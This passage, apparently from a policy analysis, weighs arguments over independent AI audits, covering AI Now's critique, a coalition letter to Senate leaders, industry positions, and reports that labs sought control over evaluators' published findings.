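The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies concentration in the technology industry, argued in an analysis of algorithmic accountability that audits "run the risk of entrenching power within the tech industry" and draw attention away from structural remedies. It also objected that audits put most of the burden of accountability on people with the fewest resources. In a September 2026 remark that the institute republished, its co-executive director, Amba Kak, called for oversight that can work without the industry's consent.

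Other groups that campaign against concentrated power want audits anyway. In September the Tech Oversight Project, Demand Progress Action and Public Knowledge signed a letter to Senate leaders with safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), calls for mandatory, independent audits under standards set by the government. The signatories also want Congress to let states go further. They do not discuss the effect on smaller developers or say whether they would accept thresholds or shared costs.

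AI Now's objection is strongest against an audit that the developer pays for, scopes and redacts. It is weaker against a right of access for researchers, because that access would give outsiders some of the evidence they need to argue for structural remedies. A competition authority that wanted to break up or restrain a lab would also need to know how the lab works.

Sceptics of regulation are similarly suspicious of the labs. David Sacks, the White House adviser who dismissed calls for oversight as regulatory capture, sees that as a reason for fewer rules, while AI Now wants stronger rules that the industry cannot control. Fewer rules would spare start-ups the fixed costs, but the hospital would have to rely on reputation, which also favours incumbents.

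The labs disagree. OpenAI backed California's new laws on AI auditors and verification organisations, and Anthropic has recommended a computing threshold that would cover more of its own models. xAI, which has fewer customers than either, told a court that publishing facts about training data mainly helps competitors. Each position fits the company's commercial interests to some degree, but it may still be sincere.

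Support for audits from the largest labs is therefore weak evidence that audits would protect them. The terms they resist are more informative. Reuters' sources said in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what embedded evaluators publish. An incumbent that accepts an audit but controls the report can say it was audited, while its customers still cannot compare it with other labs.
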